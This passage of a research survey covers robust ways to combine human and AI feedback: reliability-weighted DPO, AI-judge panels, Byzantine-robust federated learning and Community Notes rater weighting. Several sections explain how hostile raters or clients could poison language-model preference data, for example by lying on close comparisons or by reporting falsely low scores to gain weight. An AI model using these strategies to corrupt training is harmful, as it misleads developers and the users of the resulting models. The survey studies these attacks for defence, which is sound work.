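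Reversing votes recovers information that a filter would discard, but it suits robot control better than chatbots. Hosseini and colleagues note that people seldom have different tastes in robot control. Because chatbot raters do have different tastes, negative trust, like negative log-odds weights, could count a sincere minority's votes in favor of the answers it rejected. The rule also gives hostile raters a second way to gain influence, since someone who has brought their trust down to −1 can promote B by voting for A. A rule that never lets trust fall below zero would ignore that person's votes.

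### Weighting each comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, sit between robust losses and rater weights. They give every comparison its own reliability w and assume that

P(recorded choice) = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

A weight of 1 trusts the label, one half ignores it, and 0 reverses it. With as many weights as comparisons, the data alone can't determine them, so a penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit and repeats these steps:

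1. Divide each comparison's reward gap by a robust measure of spread based on the median absolute deviation.
2. Keep w = 1 if the model agrees with the label or contradicts it by less than a cut-off.
3. Lower w for stronger contradictions.
4. Train on the reweighted comparisons.

The language-model experiments used a cut-off of 0.85 spreads. In the first round, this gives a weight of 0.91 to a label that the model contradicts by one spread and 0.66 to a label contradicted by two. Later rounds can lower the weights further, but at these settings they stay above one half, so the method discounts suspicious labels without reversing them.

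This only partly connects the two approaches. If all of a rater's comparisons shared one w, the formula would describe rater weighting, and Luo and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT, an older method, does this. Their own weights, like those in Huber's estimator, depend on how badly a label currently fits, not on who gave it.

They also prove a limit that favours keeping records. Suppose the true gap between two answers is d, and the recorded label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. Even with the true gap known, nobody can tell which from that one label with an error rate below

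1 / (1 + e^|d|)

If 60% of people prefer an answer, judgments about whether a single label was reversed will be wrong 40% of the time, hardly better than guessing. But if a rater reverses either every label or none, using 100 of their labels on such questions to judge which would reduce the error to about 2%.

In simulations with known errors, all methods used the same clean validation data for tuning. The R3M-type method in the table is a simpler statistical version of R3M. Each method's relative error is the distance between the estimated and true reward weights, divided by the size of the true weights.

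| Method | Relative error, random flips | Relative error, flips tied to a feature | Share of flagged labels that were false, clear-cut flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.63 | 0.67 | |
| Trimmed likelihood | 0.41 | 0.56 | 95% |
| R3M-type method | 0.39 | 0.55 | 19% |
| Luo and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.53 | 91% |

The robust methods perform similarly, and simple trimming identifies clear-cut errors as precisely as the new method. Most of the improvement over ordinary training is in the size of the reward weights. The angle between the estimated and true weights, which determines how the model ranks answers, barely changed. Under random flips, it was 0.383 for ordinary training and 0.378 for the new method. Under flips tied to a feature, it was 0.591 and 0.566, while training on the correct labels gave 0.153. Random flips mostly make every preference look weaker, but errors that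 lean in one direction cause the model to learn the wrong preference, and none of these methods corrected much of that.

Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons after randomly flipping some of the labels. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels. PLC-DPO is a recent competing method that mixes every comparison with its reversal.

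| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DPO corrected for the known flip rate | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The new method maintained its win rate as the labels got worse, though its consistency proofs don't cover the settings used here. It flagged about 30% of the false labels, but at least half of the labels it flagged as false were in fact correct. PLC-DPO did equally well even though it was no better than chance at finding the false labels, which received 10%, 20% and 30% of its correction at the three flip rates. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. A higher win rate on corrupted data is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the corruption.

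### A geometric median of AI judges

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) apply a classical robust estimator directly to scores, but their raters are language models. A panel of AI judges scores an answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The method combines these scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' score vectors, rather than the usual average.

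The experiments used panels of three judges and replaced a random share of the judges' scores with bad ones. On HelpSteer2, the researchers replaced 30% of the scores with random combinations of 0s and 4s, the lowest and highest marks. One panel's typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Taking the median of each quality separately did worse than the geometric median, because a 0 or 4 may look normal for one quality even when the combination is strange. With all-zero or exactly inverted scores, the mean and the geometric median stayed within 0.3 of each other.

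When 40% of scores came from a distribution with extreme outliers, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was 9.2. Even the smaller error is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 4, and rejecting scores outside that range would have prevented both. With only three judges, each with a 40% chance of giving a bad score, there is a 35% chance that at least two scores are bad, in which case no median is reliable.

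On clean data, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%, and typically by about 1%. That small increase is worth accepting for protection against judges that fail separately. However, the geometric median can't remove a bias the judges share, and their scores had correlations of 0.49 to 0.71. By Acharya and colleagues' formula, three such judges are equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.5 independent ones. The main experiments didn't test weights based on each judge's past accuracy.

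### Random flips, fixed raters and adaptive attackers

Random flips are the mildest threat in these experiments because they weaken preferences more than they redirect them. Xu and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues in some of their simulations, tied errors to features of the comparison, which is closer to a shared bias. Hosseini and colleagues modelled fixed bad raters who lie on every comparison, which makes them the easiest kind to detect from their labels. Huang and colleagues used only the disagreement already present in their data.

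None of these experiments includes raters who adapt to the rule, but the formulas suggest what such raters would do. Robust losses discount labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions, so an attacker would lie about close comparisons, which are also the easiest to reverse. In the method of Luo and colleagues, a false label keeps its full weight if it contradicts the model's prediction by less than 0.85 spreads. In the rule of Xu and colleagues with ε = 0.2, a false label has ten times as much influence when the model assigns it a probability of 33% as when the model assigns it 1%. Against rater weights, an attacker would do better to label most items honestly and lie about a few targets, as described earlier, because a single trust parameter averages over the honest and false labels.

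None of the language-model experiments directly compares rater weights with robust methods that ignore raters' identities. Only Hosseini and colleagues made that comparison, using simulated raters in robot control. Cao and colleagues compared their method with Hölder-DPO only where all labels belonged to one virtual rater, and on MultiPref they compared it only with DPO. Luo and colleagues compared trimming with weights only in simulations, and they weighted comparisons rather than raters. MultiPref would allow a direct test with a language model, since its raters are identified and several of them judged each pair. Researchers could replace some raters' votes with coordinated false ones on chosen topics, train one model with a robust loss and another with rater weights, and measure accuracy on those topics separately from the rest.

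## Experiments in federated learning

A model update in federated learning can contain millions of numbers, one for each model parameter, which gives a hostile client many places to hide a harmful change. Honest clients' updates also differ because their data differ. Researchers call a client that may send anything "Byzantine". Most experiments with Byzantine clients train image classifiers, and only a few recent ones involve preference feedback.

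### Medians for vectors

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean apply the median and trimmed mean to each parameter separately. The geometric median, which Acharya and colleagues used for panels of AI judges, treats each update as a single point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

These rules can give different results even when every client is honest. Suppose three clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean and the geometric median are both (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change, although every client sent a nonzero update.

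Another common rule, Krum, selects one client's whole update. It adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f the number of hostile ones it should tolerate, and picks the update with the smallest total. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of small groups of hospitals, also describes a weighted geometric median, which is the point with the smallest weighted total distance to all the updates. If the weights reflect how much data each hospital holds, and one hospital holds more than half the data, the result is that hospital's update, because moving away from it always adds more to the weighted total than it can save elsewhere.

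### The cost of many coordinates

With 10% contamination, the worst-case bias of a median is 0.14 standard deviations. If the coordinate-wise median is off by that much in each of a million coordinates, its total distance from the right answer is 0.14 × √1,000,000 = 140 standard deviations. Attackers can achieve this without extreme values. An update that lies one standard deviation above the centre in every coordinate is 1,000 standard deviations away from it, the same as a typical honest update with independent errors, but it pulls the median upward in every coordinate.

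Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, compare the resulting error rates. Let ε be the hostile share of clients, m the number of clients, n the number of examples each client holds and d the number of parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean is at most

√(εd/n + d²/(mn))

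while no method can guarantee less than

√(ε/n + d/(mn)).

The first expression is larger by a factor of √d. The part of the geometric median's error that comes from hostile clients has the same extra factor. Adding clients doesn't reduce this part of the error for any of these rules, but giving each client four times as much data halves it. The results assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the loss function has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which the loss functions of neural networks don't have.

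Filtering algorithms avoid the extra factor in the hostile part. They search for a direction in which the updates are unusually spread out, then remove or discount the updates responsible. In the example, that direction is the one in which all coordinates rise together, where honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 and the hostile ones are 1,000 away. The server's computation grows with d³ in the basic version, compared with d for the median, although Zhu and colleagues point to faster versions. Their methods performed best or close to best under five attacks on two datasets.

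### When honest clients differ

Suppose ten phones train a keyboard model, and only two of their owners write in Welsh. For a parameter that matters only in Welsh, the Welsh writers' phones each send an update of 1, and the other eight send 0. The mean is 0.2, so the model slowly learns Welsh. If the updates are instead combined using the median, or a mean that leaves out the two highest and two lowest values, the result is 0 in every round and the model never learns Welsh.

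Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed this failure with images of handwritten digits, in which some digits were much rarer than others. The first two columns of results come from 20 honest clients. The last column comes from a separate experiment with equal numbers of each digit, in which 5 of 25 clients were hostile and copied the updates of one honest client.

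| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Different data, no attack | Different data, copying attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

When clients' data differed, models trained with Krum or the medians learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. Under the copying attack, these methods did worse than the plain mean. No outlier test can detect this attack, because every hostile update is identical to an honest one.

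Centred clipping held up much better. It starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and computes

v + average of (xᵢ − v), with each difference shortened to a length of at most τ.

Each client can therefore move the result at most τ/n away from v in one step, much like a per-contributor cap. This method still counts the two Welsh phones, unlike the median, because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them.

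Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed bucketing, which averages small random groups of clients before applying a robust rule. When clients split almost evenly between +1 and −1, about half of all random pairs average 0, a quarter +1 and a quarter −1, so the median of the pairs is 0 instead of one of the extremes. But each hostile client contaminates its whole group. If three of 20 clients are hostile (15%), they can affect three of the ten pairs (30%). *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky draw may leave the groups no more alike than the clients were, so bucketing has no worst-case guarantee. The paper's alternative averages each update with its nearest neighbours, and it had consistently lower error in the paper's tests.

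### Small biases over many rounds

Training takes many rounds, and an attacker can add a bias in each one that is too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proves that any rule that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds leaves some error in the worst case, however long training lasts. The result applies to the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum.

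Their remedy is momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, the directions in which its data would move the model:

new average = (1 − β) × current gradient + β × old average

Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and a hostile client adds a bias of 0.5 in every round. A bias of half a standard deviation looks normal in a single round. With β = 0.9, independent noise in the honest clients' averages eventually shrinks to a standard deviation of 0.23, while the bias remains 0.5, which is now more than two standard deviations. With β = 0.99, the bias is about seven standard deviations. The server can then apply any suitable robust rule to the averages.

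In experiments on photographs with 25 clients, usually five of them hostile, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and centred clipping did best against almost every attack. The approach uses each client's history without estimating the client's quality, but it needs stable identities, because a phone that takes part only once has no history to average. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no method can remove the error if different clients can turn hostile in each round.

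### Reliability weights from crowdsourcing

*RobustFed* (Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, 2021) treats clients as crowd workers and each model parameter as a question with a numerical answer. Its method is much like the truth discovery method CRH, but starts from the median and uses distances instead of squared distances. It weights each client by its reliability, calculated as log(total distance of all clients from the estimate / this client's distance).

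This weight falls slowly with distance. Suppose seven honest clients are at a distance of 1 from the median and three hostile ones are at the same point, at a distance of 100. Each honest client gets a weight of 5.7 and each hostile one gets 1.1. The hostile clients have 8% of the total weight, but they move the first weighted average by nearly 8. At a distance of 1,000 they would move it by more than 50, so the reliability weights don't bound their influence.

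Two refinements address this. One drops clients whose reliability is more than one standard deviation from the median. The other adds statistics from earlier rounds to the comparison. The table gives accuracy on pictures of clothing with ten clients, three of them malicious.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Reliability weights | With outliers dropped | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
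| Random noise in updates | 10.0% | 89.2% | 81.3% | 90.6% | 84.6% |
| Reversed labels in one class | 79.1% | 77.6% | 14.6% | 80.4% | 83.5% |
| Noisy images | 89.3% | 89.2% | 84.1% | 87.7% | 89.0% |

When labels were reversed, the basic method rated the malicious clients as more reliable than the honest ones. Tahmasebian and colleagues suggest that the malicious clients' large updates dominated the estimate and so ended up close to it. Dropping suspiciously reliable clients as well as unreliable ones corrected most of the damage.

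Weighting clients by their history helped most with reversed labels, where it scored six points higher than the median, but under random noise the median scored nearly five points higher. On handwritten digits with the same ten clients in every round, the median scored higher even with reversed labels, at 97.8% compared with 96.3%. Every client had similar data, so these tests don't show whether the weights would penalise an honest client with unusual data.

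### Newer trust weights

Newer methods learn the weights together with the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) look for the client weights and model parameters that together give the lowest weighted loss. No client's weight may exceed a cap t, and at most s clients may have nonzero weight. With ten clients, t = 1/7 and s = 7, the method must exclude three clients and weight the other seven equally. A higher cap lets it give some of the seven more weight than others.

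The server tries out an update, and each client reports its loss with that update. Reporting a lower loss raises a client's weight, so a hostile client has a reason to lie, although the cap limits how much it can gain. Parsa and colleagues tested five attacks on two datasets and found that their method consistently outperformed existing robust rules, especially when clients' data differed widely and many clients were malicious.

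Results with a language model are less encouraging. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B with ten clients, 30% of them malicious, on two mixtures of data. It compared plain averaging with two robust rules, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum (which averages several of Krum's best-ranked updates), and with FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. On one mixture, an AI judge scored the model's safety at 14.8 under plain averaging, 20.6 under Multi-Krum, 18.1 under FoolsGold and 11.4 under the trimmed mean. On the other, plain averaging scored 7.9 and all three defences scored lower, with Multi-Krum the lowest at 4.4.

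The server drew only three of the ten clients in each round, so malicious clients formed a majority in about 18% of rounds, and no median can work in those rounds. Krum isn't properly defined for three clients of whom one may be hostile, because n − f − 2 is then zero, which leaves no neighbours to compare.

A server can also compare clients with a reference it trusts. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes FLTrust, in which the server holds a small trusted dataset and weights clients by how closely the direction of their updates matches its own, much like weighting raters by their answers to gold questions. *FedGreed* (2025) instead uses clients' losses, and reports that its model converges even when malicious clients equal or outnumber honest ones. Such a guarantee needs some information that the malicious clients don't control, as it would with a hostile majority of raters.

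Using trusted data for preferences raises the question of whose judgement the data represent. For example, *Vision Paper* (2026) notes that a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions may send the same update as an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. It suggests using a few trusted clients to define a safe region, or checking proposed preferences against known safe behaviour, but concedes that neither solves the underlying problem.

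### Federated preference models

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, presented at the 2025 machine learning conference ICLR, developed two ways to train on preferences that stay with the clients. The simpler one, FedBis, works as follows:

1. Each client trains a selector, a small language model that reads a prompt and two answers and picks one, on its own past choices.
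2. The server combines the clients' selectors by weighted averaging and sends the result back. This repeats for 500 rounds.
3. The final selector chooses between pairs of answers that the server's main language model has written.
4. The server trains the main model on those choices with DPO.

FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors for clients with different tastes. Each client reports how well each selector predicts its choices, and the server assigns the client to the selector that fits best while keeping the groups equal in size. The selectors then decide each comparison by majority vote.

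In the summarisation task, each of the 53 clients held one human rater's judgements. An AI judge preferred the untrained Gemma-2B model's summaries to human-written ones 67.3% of the time. FedBis raised this to between 77.3% and 86.7%, depending on which of three models served as the selector. FedBiscuit, which used three selectors at once, reached 78.5% to 83.8% and beat FedBis with only one of the three selector models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the raters having met regularly to agree on standards, which left little disagreement for separate groups to capture.

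In a question-answering test with 200 clients, LLaMA-2-7B's win rate against GPT-4 was 4.8% before training, 5.3% after training with FedBis and 5.6% with FedBiscuit. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.3 points, so the difference between them is too small to show which method is better.

The experiments included no hostile clients, and weighted averaging does not limit the effect of any one client's update. In FedBiscuit, the other selectors could outvote a corrupted one, but a client could report false losses to choose which selector it trains. With 200 clients split equally among three selectors, a minority of 40 has to share its selector with about 27 others, and the other two selectors can outvote that selector.

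### Weights for the worst-served groups

In Srewa and colleagues' system, the language model Gemma-2B predicts how people in each country answered 2,554 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Each country scores the predictions by how closely they match its preferences and sends the scores to a server, which combines them by taking the minimum, the maximum, the average or an adaptive combination.

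The adaptive rule keeps a history h of each country's scores and gives country g the weight

α_g = e^((1 − h_g)/T) / sum of the same expression over all countries

where T, the temperature, is 0.1. It then combines the current scores r_g into

log(average of e^(α_g r_g)).

A low history means a high weight, so the rule favours the countries that the model has served worst, the reverse of performance weighting.

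On the task of ranking answer options, the adaptive rule scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging, 0.54 for the maximum and 0.53 for the minimum. A perfect score is 1, and getting the top places right counts for more. For the worst-served country, plain averaging did slightly better than the adaptive rule, with 0.47 against 0.45. On the task of predicting the full spread of answers, the differences between the rules were mostly small.

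Two of the measures on that second task are distances, so a lower number means a better match. Taken literally, the formula would favour the best-served countries. *APPA*, an April 2026 successor by the same researchers, fixes this by subtracting such distances from 1. It also tests three models and adds a survey of demographic groups in the United States. The table shows the worst-served country's score in the international survey.

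| Task and model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, Gemma-2-2B | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Spread of answers, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| Spread of answers, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |

The largest gain over plain averaging was 28%, in the first ranking row. Results for the American groups were more mixed. With Qwen3-0.6B, the minimum rule averaged 0.823 on the spread of answers, compared with 0.780 for APPA.

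APPA also beat plain averaging on the average score, by 0.861 to 0.839 in the first row's experiment. This is odd because plain averaging trains the model directly for that score. Some of the advantage may come from chance differences between training runs, and the results have no error ranges that would help rule this out. The target for each country is also another model's prediction of its preferences, which may differ from what people there would say.

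### What a false low score would do

Neither paper reports an attack on the adaptive weights or tests one. The consequences of a false report follow from the published formulas, however.

Suppose four countries all have a history of 0.8. Each has a weight of e²/(4e²) = 0.25. If one of them instead reports 0.6 until its history settles there, its weight becomes

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3e²) = 54.6 / 76.8 = 0.71

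and each of the others falls to 0.096. The next table shows how the four rules combine current scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The last column gives the fourth country's share of the pull on the model, meaning how much the result responds to a small change in its score compared with equal changes in all four.

| Rule | Combined score | Fourth country's share of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 25% |
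| Minimum | 0.60 | 100% |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0% |
| Adaptive | 0.18 | 78% |

The adaptive figure of 0.18 is on a different scale from the others, so only its changes matter. Under this rule, raising the fourth country's score by 0.1 is worth lowering the other three scores by up to about 0.35.

Both systems replace the adaptive weights with a plain average when the countries' scores are similar enough, as measured by a fairness index that is 1 when all scores are equal. These four scores give an index of 0.987. The 2025 version switches at 0.9, so it would use the plain average here and the false report would bring no benefit. APPA switches at 0.99, so it would still use the adaptive weights.

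The designers intended this result if the report of 0.6 is true, but if it is false, the country has tripled its influence while giving up little. It can subtract 0.2 from its score for every answer without changing its preferences between answers, as long as no score would fall below zero. This achieves nothing under plain averaging, because lowering every combined score by a constant doesn't change which answers are best. The minimum rule is even more vulnerable to false reports than the adaptive rule.

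A country gains little from a single false report, because APPA's history keeps 80% of its old value in each round. After one report of 0.6, the country's history is 0.76 and its weight is 0.33. Its weight rises to 0.56 after five such reports and 0.67 after ten. A country that expects the others to understate has a reason to do so too. If three countries report 0.6 and one honest country reports 0.8, the honest country's weight falls to 0.04. If all four report 0.6, their weights are equal again and none of them gains.

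Low scores can also arise innocently, when a country's data are so noisy that its scores are close to random and no answer consistently scores well. APPA's weights are meant to correct themselves as a badly served group's scores improve, but this country's scores would stay low and its weight would stay high. Performance weighting would reduce the influence of the same data.

A higher temperature reduces the gain from understating scores. At T = 1, the report of 0.6 raises the weight only to 0.29. Capping each country's weight at twice any other's would limit it to 0.40. Both changes also give less help to a country that really is badly served. The server could instead calculate the histories from an independent survey, which is feasible for countries but harder for private groups whose data the system is supposed to protect. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) examines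 how rules, metrics and audits affect clients' incentives to manipulate. Here an audit would have to check the preferences behind the scores, because a client could run the scoring software correctly on false data.

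## Evidence from Community Notes and Tournesol

Most of the bad raters in the experiments so far were simulated, but two public rating systems have to deal with real ones. In Community Notes, on the social network X, volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. On Tournesol, run by a Swiss association, users compare two YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. Both systems are open to the public, and some people have political reasons to manipulate the results. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of contributors voting notes down for political reasons.

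Both systems are also unusually open to inspection. X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and its data. Tournesol's code is open source, and outsiders can audit the comparisons that users choose to make public.

### What carries over to preference feedback

These raters rate notes and videos rather than chatbot answers, although AI systems now write some of the notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that, among notes with enough ratings for a verdict, 88.8% of AI-written notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human-written ones.

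The aggregation problem is otherwise much the same, with no known correct answers and a lot of sincere disagreement, so evidence on how a rule responds to hostile raters should carry over fairly well. But X looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful, which may not be what a chatbot developer wants to measure.

Contributors also choose what to rate, so the members of a hostile group can all rate the same note. A developer can prevent this by assigning comparisons to annotators, but not when collecting thumbs-up clicks. But a false score for a note mostly affects that note, whereas a reward model trained on false comparisons can apply the error to answers nobody has judged.

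### A term for each rater's viewpoint

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe an early rule under which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large enough group could meet that threshold without support from anybody else. On 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced its voting rule with a statistical model called matrix factorisation. The model predicts rater i's rating of note j as

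rᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢδⱼ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, αᵢ is the rater's leniency and βⱼ is the note's quality. γᵢ is the rater's viewpoint and δⱼ is the note's slant, so their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way. The model estimates all these parameters together by minimising the squared prediction errors plus penalties that pull the parameters towards zero. It uses no data on the raters' politics, but raters who often agree with each other end up with similar viewpoints.

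The basic rule publishes a note if β is above 0.40 and δ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For example, suppose μ is 0.17, all raters are equally lenient (α = 0), and every rater has a viewpoint of +0.5 or −0.5. Ignoring the penalties, the model gives these results:

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from viewpoint +0.5 | 60 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| "Helpful" ratings from viewpoint −0.5 | 0 of 4 | 24 of 30 |
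| Overall share of "helpful" ratings | 94% | 80% |
| Quality β | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Slant δ | 1.0 | 0 |

The 84% rule would publish only note 1, whereas the model publishes only note 2. Note 1 has an average rating of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Its quality is the midpoint of those averages minus μ, which is 0.33. Another 600 supporters with a viewpoint of +0.5 would not change that score. The model limits one political bloc's influence, but unlike a median, it needs a history for each rater. It uses that history to estimate which side each rater is on, not how well they judge.

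Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, found in surveys that people of different political affiliations considered the model's choices more helpful than the 84% rule's. However, an accurate note may fail because one side rejects it. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes, 135 million ratings and data on political positions in 13 countries. They attribute this weakness on polarising content to the design of Community Notes.

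### A pass mark for raters

The deployed system also uses a simple form of performance weighting. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines a rater's score as

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of eligible ratings, s is how many of them matched the note's final verdict, and h is how many notes the rater called helpful although others overwhelmingly flagged them as abusive. A rating is eligible only if the rater submitted it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before its verdict. This prevents raters from improving their records by copying known verdicts. Raters with a score below 0.66 drop out of the second round of scoring, in which everyone else counts equally. A rater with 24 matches in 30 eligible ratings scores 0.80, but one "helpful" rating for an abusive note lowers the score to 0.47.

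The verdicts come from the raters' own judgements, so this score has the usual weakness of agreement-based weights. To find out how large a hostile group has to be to exploit it, Truong and colleagues ran the open-source code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters on 20,000 notes. Hostile raters rated poor notes honestly but voted against notes good enough to publish. The filter removed most of them when they made up less than about 10% of raters. At about 12%, they shifted the verdicts so far that the filter no longer detected them, and the system stopped publishing any genuinely helpful notes.

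Hostile raters who targeted only notes with a particular slant had to make up about 20% of all raters to block every helpful note with that slant. Notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by slant, the share of hostile raters needed to block 90% of the targeted notes could fall as low as 5%.

Even without hostile raters, the simulated system failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. The two tests also differed in other ways, but a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the gap.

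### Why predictable partisans look reliable

A pass mark ignores differences among the raters who pass. Inverse-variance weighting would account for these differences but, as mentioned earlier, would favor pure partisans. Goyal and colleagues trace this problem to the viewpoint term.

A pure partisan, who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other, provides no information about quality. But the viewpoint term predicts these ratings almost perfectly, so the partisan's error variance is close to zero and their weight is very large. A careful rater whose politics don't fit a single left–right scale is harder to predict. If the partisan's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the careful rater's 0.4, the partisan gets 16 times the weight. Goyal and colleagues calculated such weights from Community Notes data and found that they rose sharply as raters' viewpoints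 became more extreme.

The same problem could affect preference training. For example, Cao and colleagues' method raises a rater's estimated reliability when the language model being trained agrees with the rater's labels. If that model has learned to favour long answers, a rater who always picks the longer answer will look reliable.

### One learned weight per rater

Goyal and colleagues' alternative, Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization (QS-MF), dates from April 2026. It adds one number to the model for each rater:

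rᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + ρᵢβⱼ + γᵢδⱼ

Here ρᵢ is the sensitivity to quality introduced earlier, which serves as the rater's quality estimate. If ρ is 1 for everybody, this is the original model. As before, dᵢⱼ is the part of a rating left after removing μ, leniency and viewpoint. Training repeats two steps five times:

1. Keep every ρᵢ fixed and fit the other numbers. If the notes' slants are also held fixed, a note's quality is the sum of ρᵢdᵢⱼ over its raters, divided by the sum of ρᵢ² plus a penalty constant.
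2. Keep the other numbers fixed and update each rater's sensitivity.

The update in step 2 is

ρᵢ = (Σ dᵢⱼβⱼ + λ) / (Σ βⱼ² + λ), or zero if this is negative

with both sums over the notes that the rater has judged. The first sum is large if the rater's remaining scores rise and fall with the notes' quality. A perfectly predictable partisan has d = 0 on every note, which makes this sum zero. The rater who got the greatest weight under the inverse-variance rule therefore gets very little here, provided their record is long enough.

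The constant λ, which is about 2.2 with Goyal and colleagues' settings, sets how strongly the weight shrinks towards 1. If the average squared quality of the notes is 0.1, a rater who ignores quality has a weight of 0.69 after 10 ratings, 0.18 after 100 and 0.02 after 1,000.

In the real data, the weights were much closer together. The lowest 1% of raters had weights below 0.48 and the highest 1% had weights above 1.45. A rater's weight hardly correlated with how extreme their viewpoint was (−0.075), so the method largely avoids rewarding partisans.

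### Results on 45 million ratings

The data cover 412,381 raters and 365,431 notes from May to October 2024, the six months before the US presidential election. Goyal and colleagues first checked whether sensitivity is a stable trait by randomly splitting each rater's ratings into two halves and measuring sensitivity in each. The two measurements correlated at 0.33 among raters with 20 to 50 ratings and at 0.89 among those with at least 500. Raters do seem to differ in sensitivity, but measuring the difference well takes many ratings per rater.

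The next test was whether learned weights reduce the number of ratings a note needs. Needing fewer ratings could shorten the delay before a note appears, for which Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours. On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, QS-MF matched the accuracy of equal weights with 26% to 40% fewer ratings.

That saving is much larger than the efficiency formula given earlier predicts. The weights have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, so equal weights should require only about 4% more ratings. Shrinkage narrows the spread of the weights, but even the unshrunken sensitivities of the most active raters imply only about 6%. The formula assumes that all raters' scores are equally noisy, and the gain could be larger if insensitive raters are also noisier. Part of the saving may also come from the design of the test, which compared each model's estimate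 with the same model's estimate a few days later. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on this test by settling quickly on a wrong value.

They then corrupted the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters. A third of these raters voted by political viewpoint, a third voted at random, and a third always chose "helpful". The learned weights separated honest from corrupted raters with an AUC of about 0.96, meaning a randomly chosen honest rater had a higher weight than a randomly chosen corrupted one about 96% of the time. With 1,000 corrupted raters, however, the average weight of those raters was still 0.48, so their influence was only roughly halved even though they misbehaved on every note.

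The coordinated attack was a harder test. Goyal and colleagues formed 100 groups of raters who each had at least 50 real ratings. Each group gave the lowest rating to good notes from the opposite side that already had at least 200 ratings, and it targeted as many notes as it had attackers. The table shows the average squared shift in the targeted notes' quality scores, measured in standard deviations.

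| Attackers and targets per group | Equal weights | QS-MF | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

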